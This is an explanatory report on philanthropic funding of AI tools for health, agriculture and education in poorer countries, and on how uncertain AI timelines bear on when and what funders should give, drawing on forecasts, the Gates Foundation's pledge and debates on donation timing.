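# Funding AI tools for health, farming and education as a hedge against uncertain AI timelines

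## What is this funding strategy, and which beliefs about AI does it depend on?

Some philanthropic funders, led by the Gates Foundation, pay for AI tools for patients, farmers and pupils in low- and middle-income countries. AI is improving fast, and nobody knows how far it will go or how soon. Funders could instead spend the money on bed nets or vaccines, or hold it until AI is stronger and cheaper. Analysts sometimes describe funding AI tools now as a hedge against this uncertainty, because the tools might do good whether AI transforms the world in a few years or not for decades.

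One such tool runs in primary-care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. While a health worker writes up a visit, a language model reads the notes and flags likely mistakes, such as a missing test or a drug that does not fit the diagnosis. The health worker can act on the warning or ignore it. Anyone who funds the tool is betting that the warnings are right often enough, and that health workers heed them often enough, to make patients healthier. Funders of most medical products make similar bets, but funding this tool is also a less usual bet on how quickly AI will improve. If much stronger AI reaches the same clinics in three years, the grant may have bought only three years of benefit. If AI stalls, the tool has to compete with bed nets for funding based on what it can do today.

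Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and science at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI timelines are estimates of when it will arrive, usually given as probabilities. Early arrival means by about 2032, late arrival means after about 2045 or never, and the middle case covers the years between.

The Nairobi tool is an AI application, meaning a tool that uses AI to deliver a service now. Preparatory work prepares institutions for transformative AI without deploying an AI tool, for instance by strengthening drug regulators, trial sites or tax systems. One programme can include both. The research organisation Rethink Priorities recommends something close to this in *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), which urges funders to pay for local infrastructure and training alongside the AI tools that depend on them.

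### Four ways to respond

A health or development funder can carry on as before, postpone spending, spend sooner, or pay for AI applications. A large funder can do several of these at once, but each depends on different assumptions about AI.

Carrying on as before makes sense if transformative AI is far off. It can also make sense if AI is close, provided that its arrival does not much change the value of what the funder already supports. For example, a child who survives malaria in 2027 would still be alive when transformative AI arrived later. Some funders may be carrying on without having settled on either belief. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Chris_Conrad (2026), a grantmaker working on alternatives to animal protein, puts at least a 50% chance on transformative AI within one to six years and thinks grantmakers outside AI are not planning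 for it. Conrad compares this with 2023 and 2024, when health and climate philanthropists failed to prepare for a Trump victory despite roughly even odds. The new administration then dismantled USAID, the US government's aid agency. Conrad wrote the post quickly and was about 70% confident in some version of its thesis, so it is better evidence of one grantmaker's worry than of how funders in general think.

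Postponing means investing the money and spending it once AI has made each dollar go further. This works only if transformative AI comes fairly soon, makes it cheaper to help poor people in particular, and leaves plenty for philanthropy to do. The last condition is in tension with the hope that AI will help a great deal. In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and skilled forecasters about deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected 500,000 deaths in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. A funder who believes the lower forecast has reason to expect much better medicine and health care later on, but should also expect most of these deaths to have been eliminated by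 2050. Money held until then also cannot save people who die in the meantime.

The same belief in early arrival can also lead funders to spend sooner. If AI is about to solve these problems, or to upset the world so badly that grants stop mattering, money does the most good if it is spent before then. But funders may also raise their budgets for other reasons. Chris_Conrad reports that some grantmakers are spending more this year because they expect a surge of donations after the AI company Anthropic sells shares to the public, and they want to make the jump less abrupt.

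The case for funding AI applications depends less on when advanced AI arrives than on what AI can do now. The funder has to believe that current models are good enough, that clinics can use them, and that a lack of knowledge causes much of the problem. Rethink Priorities argues that AI does well when information is missing, as with scarce diagnostic skill or absent early warnings, but that its value is much less clear when the problem is infrastructure, weak administration or politics. The Nairobi tool, for example, can offer a second opinion where specialists are scarce, but it cannot fix a shortage of medicines. A funder who wants applications to be worthwhile if advanced AI arrives early must also believe that something the funding buys, perhaps patient data or staff who know how to work with AI, will still be useful once better models replace the current ones.

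### When forecasters expect transformative AI

Forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) separates the time until AI has particular capabilities from the time until it has some impact in the physical world, and lists several other milestones. Most published forecasts are about capabilities, but a health funder mainly needs to know about impact.

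The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

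Their main evidence was a report by METR, an independent AI evaluator, which estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of the group's own model.

Others read the METR report more cautiously. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied only how far AI speeds up AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI research will be automated but doubt that the resulting systems will quickly master everything else, since progress in other fields may need data that is slow to collect. This objection seems important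 for a health funder, because treating patients in a busy clinic is very different from writing and testing code.

On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, the median forecast date for the first general AI system was November 2030 in a snapshot taken some months before the end of 2026. The middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

Expert surveys give later dates. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree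 before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their conditional chances gives, very roughly, an overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

The same experts seemed bolder when asked about impact. The Forecasting Research Institute also used statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technological importance, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. Some of the gap may come from comparing an average with a median, but the wording of the question clearly matters too.

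The survey dates may be too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. But Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

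In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks that when well-informed people keep disagreeing, as they do about AI timelines, everyone should spread their probabilities widely instead of picking a side. His own median date for transformative AI is 2038. Transformative AI here loosely means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred, and he gives about a one-in-five chance that it arrives in the next five years.

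If AGI is treated as a rough stand-in for transformative AI, the Metaculus forecast implies that early arrival is more likely than not. Ord's estimate is about one in five. The expert survey implies a lower chance of early arrival and a chance of about 60% or more of late arrival. Specialists have not settled the question, so a funder who plans for only one of these cases takes a large risk.

### How quickly AI's effects might spread

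Even a correct forecast of AI's capabilities might be a poor guide to when clinics will change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. They still call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research.

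Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some people expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A common reply is that the slow part is clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but they think this should lead to more discussion of what stops researchers from testing more drugs by computer simulation, and how regulators could work differently. A grant to answer those questions, or to help a regulator in a poor country act on the answers, would be preparatory work.

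Narayanan and Kapoor set out the underlying view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, and gave a hospital tool for predicting sepsis as an example.

Unreliability is one reason for such delays. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that METR's best-known measure of AI progress tracks clearly specified software tasks that a model completes half the time. By METR's rule of thumb, a model always completes about a third of such tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. A clinic with one nurse and a long queue may not be able to work around these failures the way a programmer often can.

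If this view is right, forecasts of AI capabilities give roughly the earliest date for transformative AI. A system that could do all white-collar work in 2028 would not count as transformative until the economy and science had changed, and poor countries might feel the change later still. People who expect superintelligence soon would answer that it will quickly overcome these obstacles. Nobody has seen such a system, so the dispute is hard to settle with evidence.

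The available forecasts fall between the two positions. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expects growth in advanced economies to reach 5% a year in 2050, up from about 2% over the past two decades. The median forecast for emerging and developing economies in the same scenario is close to 6%, about the same as in the 2000s. Many respondents also doubted that AI-discovered treatments would reduce deaths from the three diseases much in the near term, because poverty and inadequate health systems keep those deaths high. On Metaculus, the median forecast is that about 6.5% of people will still be living in extreme poverty five years after AGI, though only 35 people had answered.

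Slow diffusion weakens the case for postponing, since a funder could wait years for better AI and then wait again for clinics to adopt it. It strengthens the case for helping clinics adopt new tools. But it also weakens the case for funding AI applications, because the Nairobi tool faces the same obstacles today. Rethink Priorities makes a similar point about farming, where AI advice meets the problems of trust and adoption that have hampered ordinary farm advisers for decades.

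### Measuring what a grant achieves

Comparing a clinic tool with bed nets or a tutoring program requires common measures. For health, analysts often use years of healthy life, counting a year in full health as one and a year with an illness as a fraction. Preventing the death of someone who would have lived another 15 healthy years gains 15. Curing a condition that would have taken away a fifth of a person's health for five years gains one.

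Researchers can test whether a tool causes any such gain by running a randomised trial, in which they choose at random which people, clinicians or schools get the tool. Without random assignment, a tool might look effective only because the best-run clinics adopted it first.

Education researchers often report effects in standard deviations, because different tests use different scales. The standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile, and an effect of 0.3 to about the 62nd.

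Good done per dollar is the total benefit divided by the full cost, including training, equipment and staff time as well as software. AI timelines can affect this figure by changing how soon a tool is replaced. In an invented example, a clinic tool costs $1 million to set up and handles 100,000 visits a year. The set-up cost is $1 a visit if the tool is used for ten years, but $5 a visit if a better system replaces it after two years and can reuse none of the groundwork.

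## Who pays for these tools, and what reasons do they give?

The Gates Foundation has been the most active philanthropy in this field, according to a study that Rethink Priorities carried out for the funder Coefficient Giving between November 2025 and January 2026. Aid agencies and the charitable arms of technology companies also contribute. Funding was fairly small until 2026, when the Gates Foundation pledged at least $1 billion over two years.

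### From small grants to $1 billion

The Gates Foundation began with small experiments. In August 2023 it selected nearly 50 health and development projects (Gates Foundation, 2023), and Rethink Priorities puts the foundation's grants that year for language-model tools at $5 million. That is about $100,000 a project, which might pay a small team to build and test a prototype but would not put it in every clinic in a country.

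The foundation then invested $15 million in AI "scaling hubs" in Rwanda and Nigeria, which help organisations develop AI tools and put them into use. Rethink Priorities found that obstacles mostly arise when a team designs a tool and when somebody has to expand it and keep paying for it. The 2023 grants mostly helped with design, and the hubs are meant to help with the later stage.

Two partnerships with AI companies followed in 2026. In January the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, which aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary-care clinics and the communities around them in sub-Saharan Africa. Health workers would use the tools to register patients, decide who needs care most urgently and follow up after visits. The foundation's *AI for Equity* page lists a $200 million partnership with Anthropic. Pollard (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *Gates Foundation warns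 AI could widen inequality* that this work includes speeding up vaccine development and giving Anthropic's chatbot better data on local crops.

The foundation announced its largest commitment in September. It plans to spend at least $1 billion over two years, and allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) gives its rough division of the money:

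| Area | Share | Approximate sum | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 40% | $400 million | AI tutoring and teaching tools, in US classrooms and abroad |
| Health | 40% | $400 million | Diagnosis, decision support for health workers, maternal and newborn care, discovery of drugs and vaccines |
| Agriculture | 10% | $100 million | Advice for small farmers that fits their soil, weather and crops |
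| Digital foundations | 10% | $100 million | Shared groundwork, including data in languages that AI tools handle badly |

Much of this is for AI applications like the Nairobi tool. Pollard's examples include software that checks clinicians' reports for overlooked symptoms, and a tool that helps teachers rework lessons around the ideas their classes understood least. But some of the education money will go to American schools, and some of the health money to laboratories looking for new drugs. AI tools in poor countries will therefore get less than $1 billion, unless the foundation spends more than it has promised. Mark Suzman, its chief executive, expects the figure to grow, according to *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026).

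The pledge is large for this field, but $500 million a year for AI is only about 6% of the $9 billion annual payout that the Gates Foundation (2026) set in January. Suzman told Pollard the sums are also a "tiny proportion" of what technology companies spend on their commercial products.

More than 70% of the foundation's overall funding goes to maternal and child health and infectious disease, but only 40% of its AI pledge goes to health. Another 40% goes to education, perhaps because of the foundation's record in American schools. Suzman writes in his annual letter that progress there over 25 years was less than the foundation had hoped for, and that AI could play a transformative role.

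### Cash, credits and staff time

The headline value of a partnership with an AI company can include money, free use of its models and its engineers' time. Pollard does not say how much of either partnership is cash. On Horizon1000, Pollard reports that OpenAI committed $50 million "alongside the foundation" to train health workers in Rwandan clinics, in a pilot that will soon include other African countries. OpenAI may be providing all $50 million or sharing the cost with the foundation. The $200 million figure for Anthropic is also the value of a partnership, which may not equal Anthropic's own contribution.

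The mix of cash and credits affects what a clinic can buy. Suppose the $50 million is split evenly among all 1,000 clinics in Horizon1000, so each gets $50,000. If it is all cash, a clinic could spend its share on training, tablets and a better internet connection as well as the AI model. If half is credits for OpenAI's models, only $25,000 is left for everything else. The credits can't be spent on internet connections or equipment, and Rethink Priorities lists poor connections and missing equipment among the main barriers to these tools.

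A dollar of credits may also cost the company less to give than a dollar of cash, because a company that values credits at its normal prices counts its usual profit margin as part of the gift. A clinic that would otherwise have to buy access still saves the full price.

It is also unclear whether the $1 billion pledge includes the foundation's contributions to these two partnerships, so adding the three figures might count some money twice. More partnerships may follow. Suzman told Pollard that the foundation is talking to the major AI companies about how their technical resources could help, and about where their leaders should put the fortunes they expect to make.

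### The other funders

The AI for Development (AI4D) Funders Collaborative includes the British, Canadian, German, Japanese and Swedish aid agencies, the Gates Foundation and the charity Community Jameel. According to Rethink Priorities, they have together committed more than $100 million, with Britain and Canada contributing the most. The money supports infrastructure, governance and training as well as AI applications. The collaborative has also launched a £2.75 million research programme, the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, to find out which uses of AI help.

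Most published funding figures in this field are for commitments, which can take years to become payments. One exception is the figure for the GSMA Innovation Fund, which has received British and Swedish aid since 2013 and has paid out more than £28 million. But the fund supports many kinds of digital projects, so its total is a poor measure of spending on AI.

Wellcome, a British health charity, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark have a joint fund with the Gates Foundation to evaluate AI tools. The fund could be useful even if many of the tools fail, because other funders could then avoid the same mistakes.

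Google.org (Google's charitable arm) and Microsoft's AI for Good Lab helped launch a call for projects on African languages that AI models handle poorly. Rethink Priorities names both companies as supporters of the field but doesn't say how much Google.org has paid out in total.

The OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit wing, has made by far the largest promise, announcing $25 billion for health innovation and "AI resilience". Spending 4% of that would match the Gates Foundation's pledge. However, none of it has to go to poor countries, and Rethink Priorities found that OpenAI's support for socially useful applications had so far focused on the United States. One exception is an accelerator that OpenAI runs with a think tank, the Center for Global Development, to help established health and development organisations add AI to their programmes. Rethink Priorities was highly uncertain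 how much of the technology companies' interest would turn into funding, or where the money would go.

Aid agencies are likely to become less important as funders. Rethink Priorities estimates about a 70% chance that official aid for AI tools will fall over the next five to ten years, as Britain and other governments cut their aid budgets. Markus Goldstein of the Center for Global Development told Rethink Priorities that AI currently attracts a disproportionate share of aid because it is the "new shiny thing". If Goldstein is right, agencies may lose interest even if their budgets aren't cut. The field would then depend heavily on the Gates Foundation and companies that sell AI models, which might have paid for some of this work anyway.

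### How much the pledge changes

Rethink Priorities estimates that donors committed or paid about $302 million for AI tools and related work in low- and middle-income countries from 2017 to 2025, or about $33 million a year. The estimate is rough because its researchers searched for 15 minutes and found one suitable source, a 2025 review by Lin and colleagues. Lin and colleagues searched funding documents by keyword, followed leads from one document to the next, and found $410 million in funding worldwide for "AI for social good".

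Rethink Priorities then removed programmes that focused on rich countries. For programmes open to both rich and poorer countries, it assumed that half of the money went to the poorer ones.

The estimate could be too high because Lin and colleagues counted some "data science" grants that may have had little to do with AI, or too low because they left out several funding calls that did not publish a total. It also excludes OpenAI's $25 billion. Rethink Priorities thinks there is less than a 5% chance that the true figure is more than ten times higher or lower.

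Taken at face value, the Gates Foundation's two-year pledge is over three times what all donors committed in the previous nine years. It comes to $500 million a year, about 15 times the earlier annual average. The money for language data and other digital foundations, about $50 million a year, is by itself more than the earlier average for the whole field.

This comparison overstates the increase, because Rethink Priorities tried to exclude spending in rich countries and the pledge includes American classrooms. But even if all the education money stayed in the United States, the remaining $300 million a year would be about nine times the earlier average. Spending may also have grown between 2017 and 2025, in which case the increase over the most recent years would be smaller. The pledge would be a modest expansion, at roughly one and a half times the old rate, only if the true earlier total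 were about ten times the estimate.

Past funders mostly supported individual organisations. Of the 39 initiatives that Rethink Priorities identified, 25 gave grants to organisations that build or run tools. Sixteen provided something for the whole field, such as training, research, common standards or shared data, and only three of the programmes it found provided infrastructure. Coefficient Giving commissioned the study because it was considering this kind of shared support, and it has separately called for preparatory work. Under the Gates Foundation's plan, most of the money would likewise go to partners that already work on AI in clinics, schools and farms.

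### Scarcity and market failure

The foundation's leaders gave their reasons in three documents in 2026: Suzman's annual letter, an essay by Bill Gates and the yearly Goalkeepers report, which tracks progress towards the United Nations' development goals.

In *The road to 2045*, the Gates Foundation's annual letter, Suzman mainly argues that money and staff are scarce. Rich countries have withdrawn tens of billions of dollars in health and development funding, and sub-Saharan Africa is short of nearly six million health workers. Suzman thinks AI can make limited resources go further, for instance by letting each health worker care for more patients. The foundation plans to spend $200 billion and close by the end of 2045.

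This is a reason to want cheaper health care, but not evidence that AI tools are the best way to get it. In the same letter, Suzman calls vaccines the best buy in global health. Funding AI tools as well makes sense if the foundation has already paid for the best vaccine work it can find, or if AI solves problems that vaccines cannot, such as missed diagnoses. Suzman also told Bishop that AI's efficiencies cannot make up for the billions governments have cut.

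Gates relies more on market failure. In the Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report: AI, Equity, and the Choice We Can't Delay* (2026), he describes meeting Gaudence Ngendahayo, a community health worker in Rwanda. She has to judge whether a child's fever is dangerous, often without immediate access to tests, doctors or medicines. A phone with a good AI tool could help her spot a dangerous pattern or decide when to refer a patient. But Gates expects companies to build the best tools first for people who can pay, and most of Ngendahayo's patients can't.

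Language is the foundation's clearest example. According to the September announcement, more than 90% of the training data for early large language models came from English-language sources. A company has little commercial reason to collect medical conversations in a language whose speakers are few and poor. But once the data exist, many developers can use them, so collecting them is a natural thing for a philanthropy to fund.

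Rethink Priorities gives this part of the plan some support. It assessed 23 ways to remove barriers to AI tools in poorer countries, and the two highest-scoring both addressed missing local data. It had medium confidence in only one, which was to adapt leading models to languages that already have a moderate amount of data, such as Swahili. For languages with very little data, it recommends collecting more first.

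The Gates Foundation goes further in *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a joint statement with other organisations. They argue that technology is no longer the barrier and that what is missing is a decision to treat the world's languages as a shared foundation. This seems plausible for language data, but it would be too optimistic about AI tools in general. Rethink Priorities compiled 60 barriers and classed only six as specific to AI. Another 20 apply to any digital technology, and 34 are ordinary development problems, such as pilots that governments never fund or new leaders who drop their predecessors' projects. The count does not show how serious each barrier is, but better language data would not address most of them.

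### Speed, fairness and the time left

Gates (2026) makes the broadest argument in *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, an essay of 26 August 2026. He writes that AI will be either the greatest equaliser ever invented or the worst source of injustice. He warns of lost jobs, more powerful criminals and terrorists, and harm to children's development. He would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, but he does not expect one, because the economic and geopolitical incentives to go fast are too strong.

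Given that AI is coming quickly, Bill Gates wants poor people to share in the benefits. He expects the fastest gains in low-income countries to come in farming, where he thinks poor farmers will soon get better advice on seeds, soil and weather than the richest farmers get today. He does not expect the benefits to reach poor people automatically, and he sees a strong role for governments and philanthropies in spreading them.

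Gates also expects AI to spread much faster than earlier technologies. Personal computers took about 20 years to change office work, but people have less to learn with AI because they can use it in ordinary language on devices they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, and expect adoption to take decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous. If Gates is right, clinics and farmers may need less help to adopt AI, which slightly weakens his case for philanthropy. The case for grants would then depend more on whether the tools work in local conditions and whether poor people can afford them.

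Gates acknowledges that he has a stake in the subject. He made his fortune at Microsoft, still has financial ties to the technology industry, and works with Microsoft and other AI companies as chair of the Gates Foundation. He writes that any profits from his investments will go to the foundation, and leaves readers to decide whether his ties bias his judgement. This conflict of interest is a reason to give more weight to trials of the tools than to his enthusiasm for them, though it does not make his arguments wrong.

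None of these reasons is about hedging. Suzman's letter and the September announcement mention neither AI timelines nor hedges. Gates predicts in his essay that AI will affect law, medicine, manufacturing and other sectors within about a decade, and that robots will begin to compete for some physical jobs by 2030. But in the Goalkeepers report he writes that nobody, himself included, knows exactly what the future will look like even five or ten years from now.

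Gates responds to that uncertainty by calling who benefits from AI a "present-tense choice", not a long-range prediction. He came closer to planning for different timelines in a January letter that Pringle (2026) quoted in *Fortune*, which urged governments to prepare in 2026 even if the transition takes longer than he expects. But the letter was about jobs and sharing wealth, not grants for clinics or farms.

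In the September announcement, carried by allAfrica, the foundation warns that little time remains to influence who benefits from AI and how soon, but it doesn't say when the opportunity will close. Gates argues similarly about government, saying that new institutions will take years to build, so work on them has to start before AI causes a crisis.

The window could be short even without early transformative AI, if choices made now are hard to reverse. For example, a health ministry might sign a long contract for a tool that works badly in rural areas, or developers might settle on quality tests that ignore most African languages. But companies replace their models often, and a language missing from this year's model could appear in a later one. If early choices are easy to correct, delay would still deprive patients and farmers of help in the meantime, but it would not exclude them permanently.

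## When would a grant for AI tools be a hedge?

A funder who expects AI to change what money can buy has to decide when to spend as well as what to fund. Most writing on timing comes from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar. Much of this writing is about preventing AI disasters, so only some of it applies to clinics and farms.

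### The case for postponing

Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson think philanthropists should save most of their money to spend during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves very quickly because AI itself does the research. They make this case in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast conversation about early-stage research. They think markets have not priced in transformative AI, so donors who invest now could plausibly make 10 to 100 times their money. They also expect the money to buy more later, because charities now grow slowly for lack of good hires, and AI that could fully replace human workers would remove that limit.

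For a health funder, $1 million that grows tenfold could buy ten times as many bed nets, if children still need them and the price has not risen. But the likely return is disputed. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, assumes that investments grow by 5% a year after inflation. A commenter, OscarD, replied that 50–100% a year would be reasonable for funds that specialise in AI, given their past results. Over five years, $100 would become about $128 at 5% a year and about $760 at 50%. Dickens answered that a few excellent years are weak evidence about the next few, and that shares which do very well over three to five years have tended to underperform the market afterwards. If Dickens is right, a health funder gains little from investing and has to rely on AI making each dollar go further.

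MacAskill and Davidson have their own doubts about waiting to give. New donors may crowd out old ones, a richer world may offer fewer good opportunities, and people who save for years may come to care about different things. MacAskill also worries that spending well on a large scale takes practical experience, which AI may be unable to speed up. Both think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

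MacAskill estimated in a shared draft that a large donor might want to give away 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, argues for 30–50%. The main objection to the lower figure is that other future donors already hold their wealth in AI companies, so their money will grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of all the funding in a field. If everyone's investments grow tenfold and the waiting donors then start to give, the same donor's $10 billion might be 1% of a trillion-dollar total.

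That calculation assumes a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all funding, which is a poor assumption for health. A bed net protects a child whether its donor supplied half of the world's nets or a thousandth. Richer donors would fund the cheapest ways of saving lives first, so crowding would still reduce the value of waiting, but probably by less than Carol N's figures imply. Carol N's other objections apply more directly to health. New organisations take years to find out what works and earn trust, and donors learn by giving.

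MacAskill's view also depends on beliefs that many health funders may not share. As Carol N explains in a comment, he thinks that the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, and that donors may see more clearly how to steer towards the best ones once the explosion has begun. A foundation that wants fewer children to die of malaria has less to gain from waiting until then.

### The case for hurrying

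A donor might also expect later gifts to be useless. The biologist ScienceMon (2025) considers two extremes in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* If superintelligence comes soon and goes horribly, the donor won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need the help much.

CalebMaresca, replying to ScienceMon, described a future between those extremes, in which AI displaces almost all human labour. Billions of people might then have neither work nor savings, while people who own capital grow richer. Money saved for that future could be extremely valuable. So an early arrival of AI is a reason to give sooner only if it would leave donors with little to do, either because poor people share in the wealth or because nobody can help them.

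Dickens models how fast a donor might give if money stops mattering once AI takes off. The donor spreads gifts evenly over the years that remain, giving 20% of the money each year if takeoff is five years away and 10% if it is ten. A donor who thinks both equally likely applies each rule to half the money, giving 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for the next five. With a wider spread of dates and a median of seven years, the donor starts by giving around 20% a year. The model leaves out investment returns, so it cannot settle the dispute with MacAskill.

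A funder in a hurry may also choose different projects. Tristan Cook's *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* (2022) divides projects for people and animals alive today into fast and slow ones. Fast projects, such as supplying pain relief, do all their good at once, while slow projects, such as improving someone's education, produce benefits for years. If AGI cuts off those later benefits, a funder who expects it soon should spend more on fast projects.

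Suppose a fast project produces 10 units of good this year, while a slow one produces 3 units a year for ten years, or 30 in total. Suppose also that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year and would end the slow project's benefits. If that chance is 10%, the slow project's expected value is about 19.5 units, well above the fast project's 10. If it is 30%, the slow project's expected value falls to about 9.7 units, slightly below the fast project's.

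Cook's own model does this for a whole budget. For each year, it adds the good from fast spending to the good from all the slow projects still running, then multiplies the sum by the probability that AGI has not arrived:

Total good = Σ (fast benefits in year *t* + slow benefits in year *t*) × P(no AGI by year *t*)

(Cook uses continuous time, so the original has an integral instead of a sum.) The model also includes interest on unspent money, diminishing returns and the gradual fading of slow projects. In one run, the best fast project does five times as much good as the best slow one in its first year but a quarter as much over the long run. When Cook moves the median date for AGI from 2040 to 2030, the best plan puts more money into fast projects. Cook also allows for a 50% chance of a year's warning, after which the funder would spend everything on fast projects. Cook built the model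 for illustration and endorses its lessons only weakly.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that slow benefits end when AGI arrives. The higher wages that come from schooling may end if AI takes over the work. But a child saved from malaria goes on living unless AI causes a catastrophe.

The same distinction affects estimates by GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends health and development programmes based on evidence and cost. According to *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (2022), GiveWell discounted future benefits by 4% a year, of which 1.4 percentage points covered the risk that some upheaval would prevent them. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040 would put that risk alone at about 3.8% a year. Raising the total rate to 7% would reduce the estimated value of deworming by about 45%, because treated children benefit mainly through higher earnings as adults. Estimates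 for programmes that save lives would fall much less because, as *GiveWell misuses discount rates* explains, GiveWell applies the rate to future income but not to deaths prevented.

The higher rate may also be excessive. Commenters on the 2022 post pointed out that transformative AI could take years to affect the poorest countries, and that saving a life now would be worth more if AI later made that person's life longer and healthier.

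AI applications have both fast and slow benefits. If a tool helps a health worker in Nairobi catch a dangerous mistake, the patient keeps the benefit even after the tool is gone, but it takes years of visits for the benefits to justify the funder's set-up cost.

### Coefficient Giving's $1 billion

At least one large funder, Coefficient Giving, has said how AI affects its pace of giving. In December 2025 it committed $175 million for 2026 to programmes that GiveWell recommends. Seven months later it raised the sum to $1 billion and explained the change in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

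The main reason was that Coefficient Giving expects much more funding for global health in the next few years, from Good Ventures (the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz) and other donors. When many donors arrive at once, they use up the cheapest ways of saving lives and have to pay more for the next ones. A funder who expects this should spend more now, while cheap opportunities remain. Programmes also need time to hire staff and expand before they can use much larger sums.

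AI was "a secondary factor" in the decision Coefficient Giving announced. Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if handled safely, could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for health and development aid. It therefore wants to spend a fixed pot of health money faster if transformative AI becomes more likely or seems closer. The announcement's two authors have different timelines, and they call the implications for their health work "more nuanced". Good Ventures' long-standing preference for spending faster was a third reason for the decision.

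The expected money may never come. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (September 2026) that future funding depends on the value of some very volatile assets, how much of that wealth goes to philanthropy soon, and how much of the philanthropy goes to global health. It would still rather act on today's information and adjust later.

Coefficient Giving therefore responded to AI partly by funding more of what already works, such as vaccinations for children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who have had few or none. It is also offering $10–30 million for preparatory work through its *Request for Proposals*, which excludes AI applications, though it plans to keep supporting those through its ordinary grants. A funder can take short timelines seriously without putting most of its money into AI tools.

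### Hedges and robust options

A hedge is spending that does well when the rest of a funder's spending does badly. Whether a grant for AI tools is a hedge therefore depends on what else the funder supports.

In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019), economist Brigitte Roth Tran works out a version of this for foundations' investments. She considers a foundation that owns shares in a firm whose activities it opposes, such as an environmental foundation with oil shares. If oil companies thrive, pollution gets worse, but the foundation also has more money to fight it. Roth Tran calls this "mission hedging" because it makes money available when the need is greatest.

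AI shares would be a mission hedge for a health foundation only if AI increased poor people's needs. If AI caused mass unemployment, as in CalebMaresca's scenario, the shares would gain value when people needed help. But if AI made everyone much richer, the shares would gain value when the foundation's money could do the least good.

A robust option does acceptably in every case considered, even if it doesn't offset other losses. Chris_Conrad gives advice of this kind to grantmakers who work outside AI, saying they should at least make more grants that would still be useful if transformative AI arrived soon. Conrad suggests asking what would hold a field back if science became much faster. In alternative proteins, AI might solve the technical problems of growing meat from cells, and regulation would then be the main obstacle. Advocacy for better regulation would be useful whether or not AI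 solved those problems. A grantmaker who follows this advice doesn't have to predict when transformative AI will arrive.

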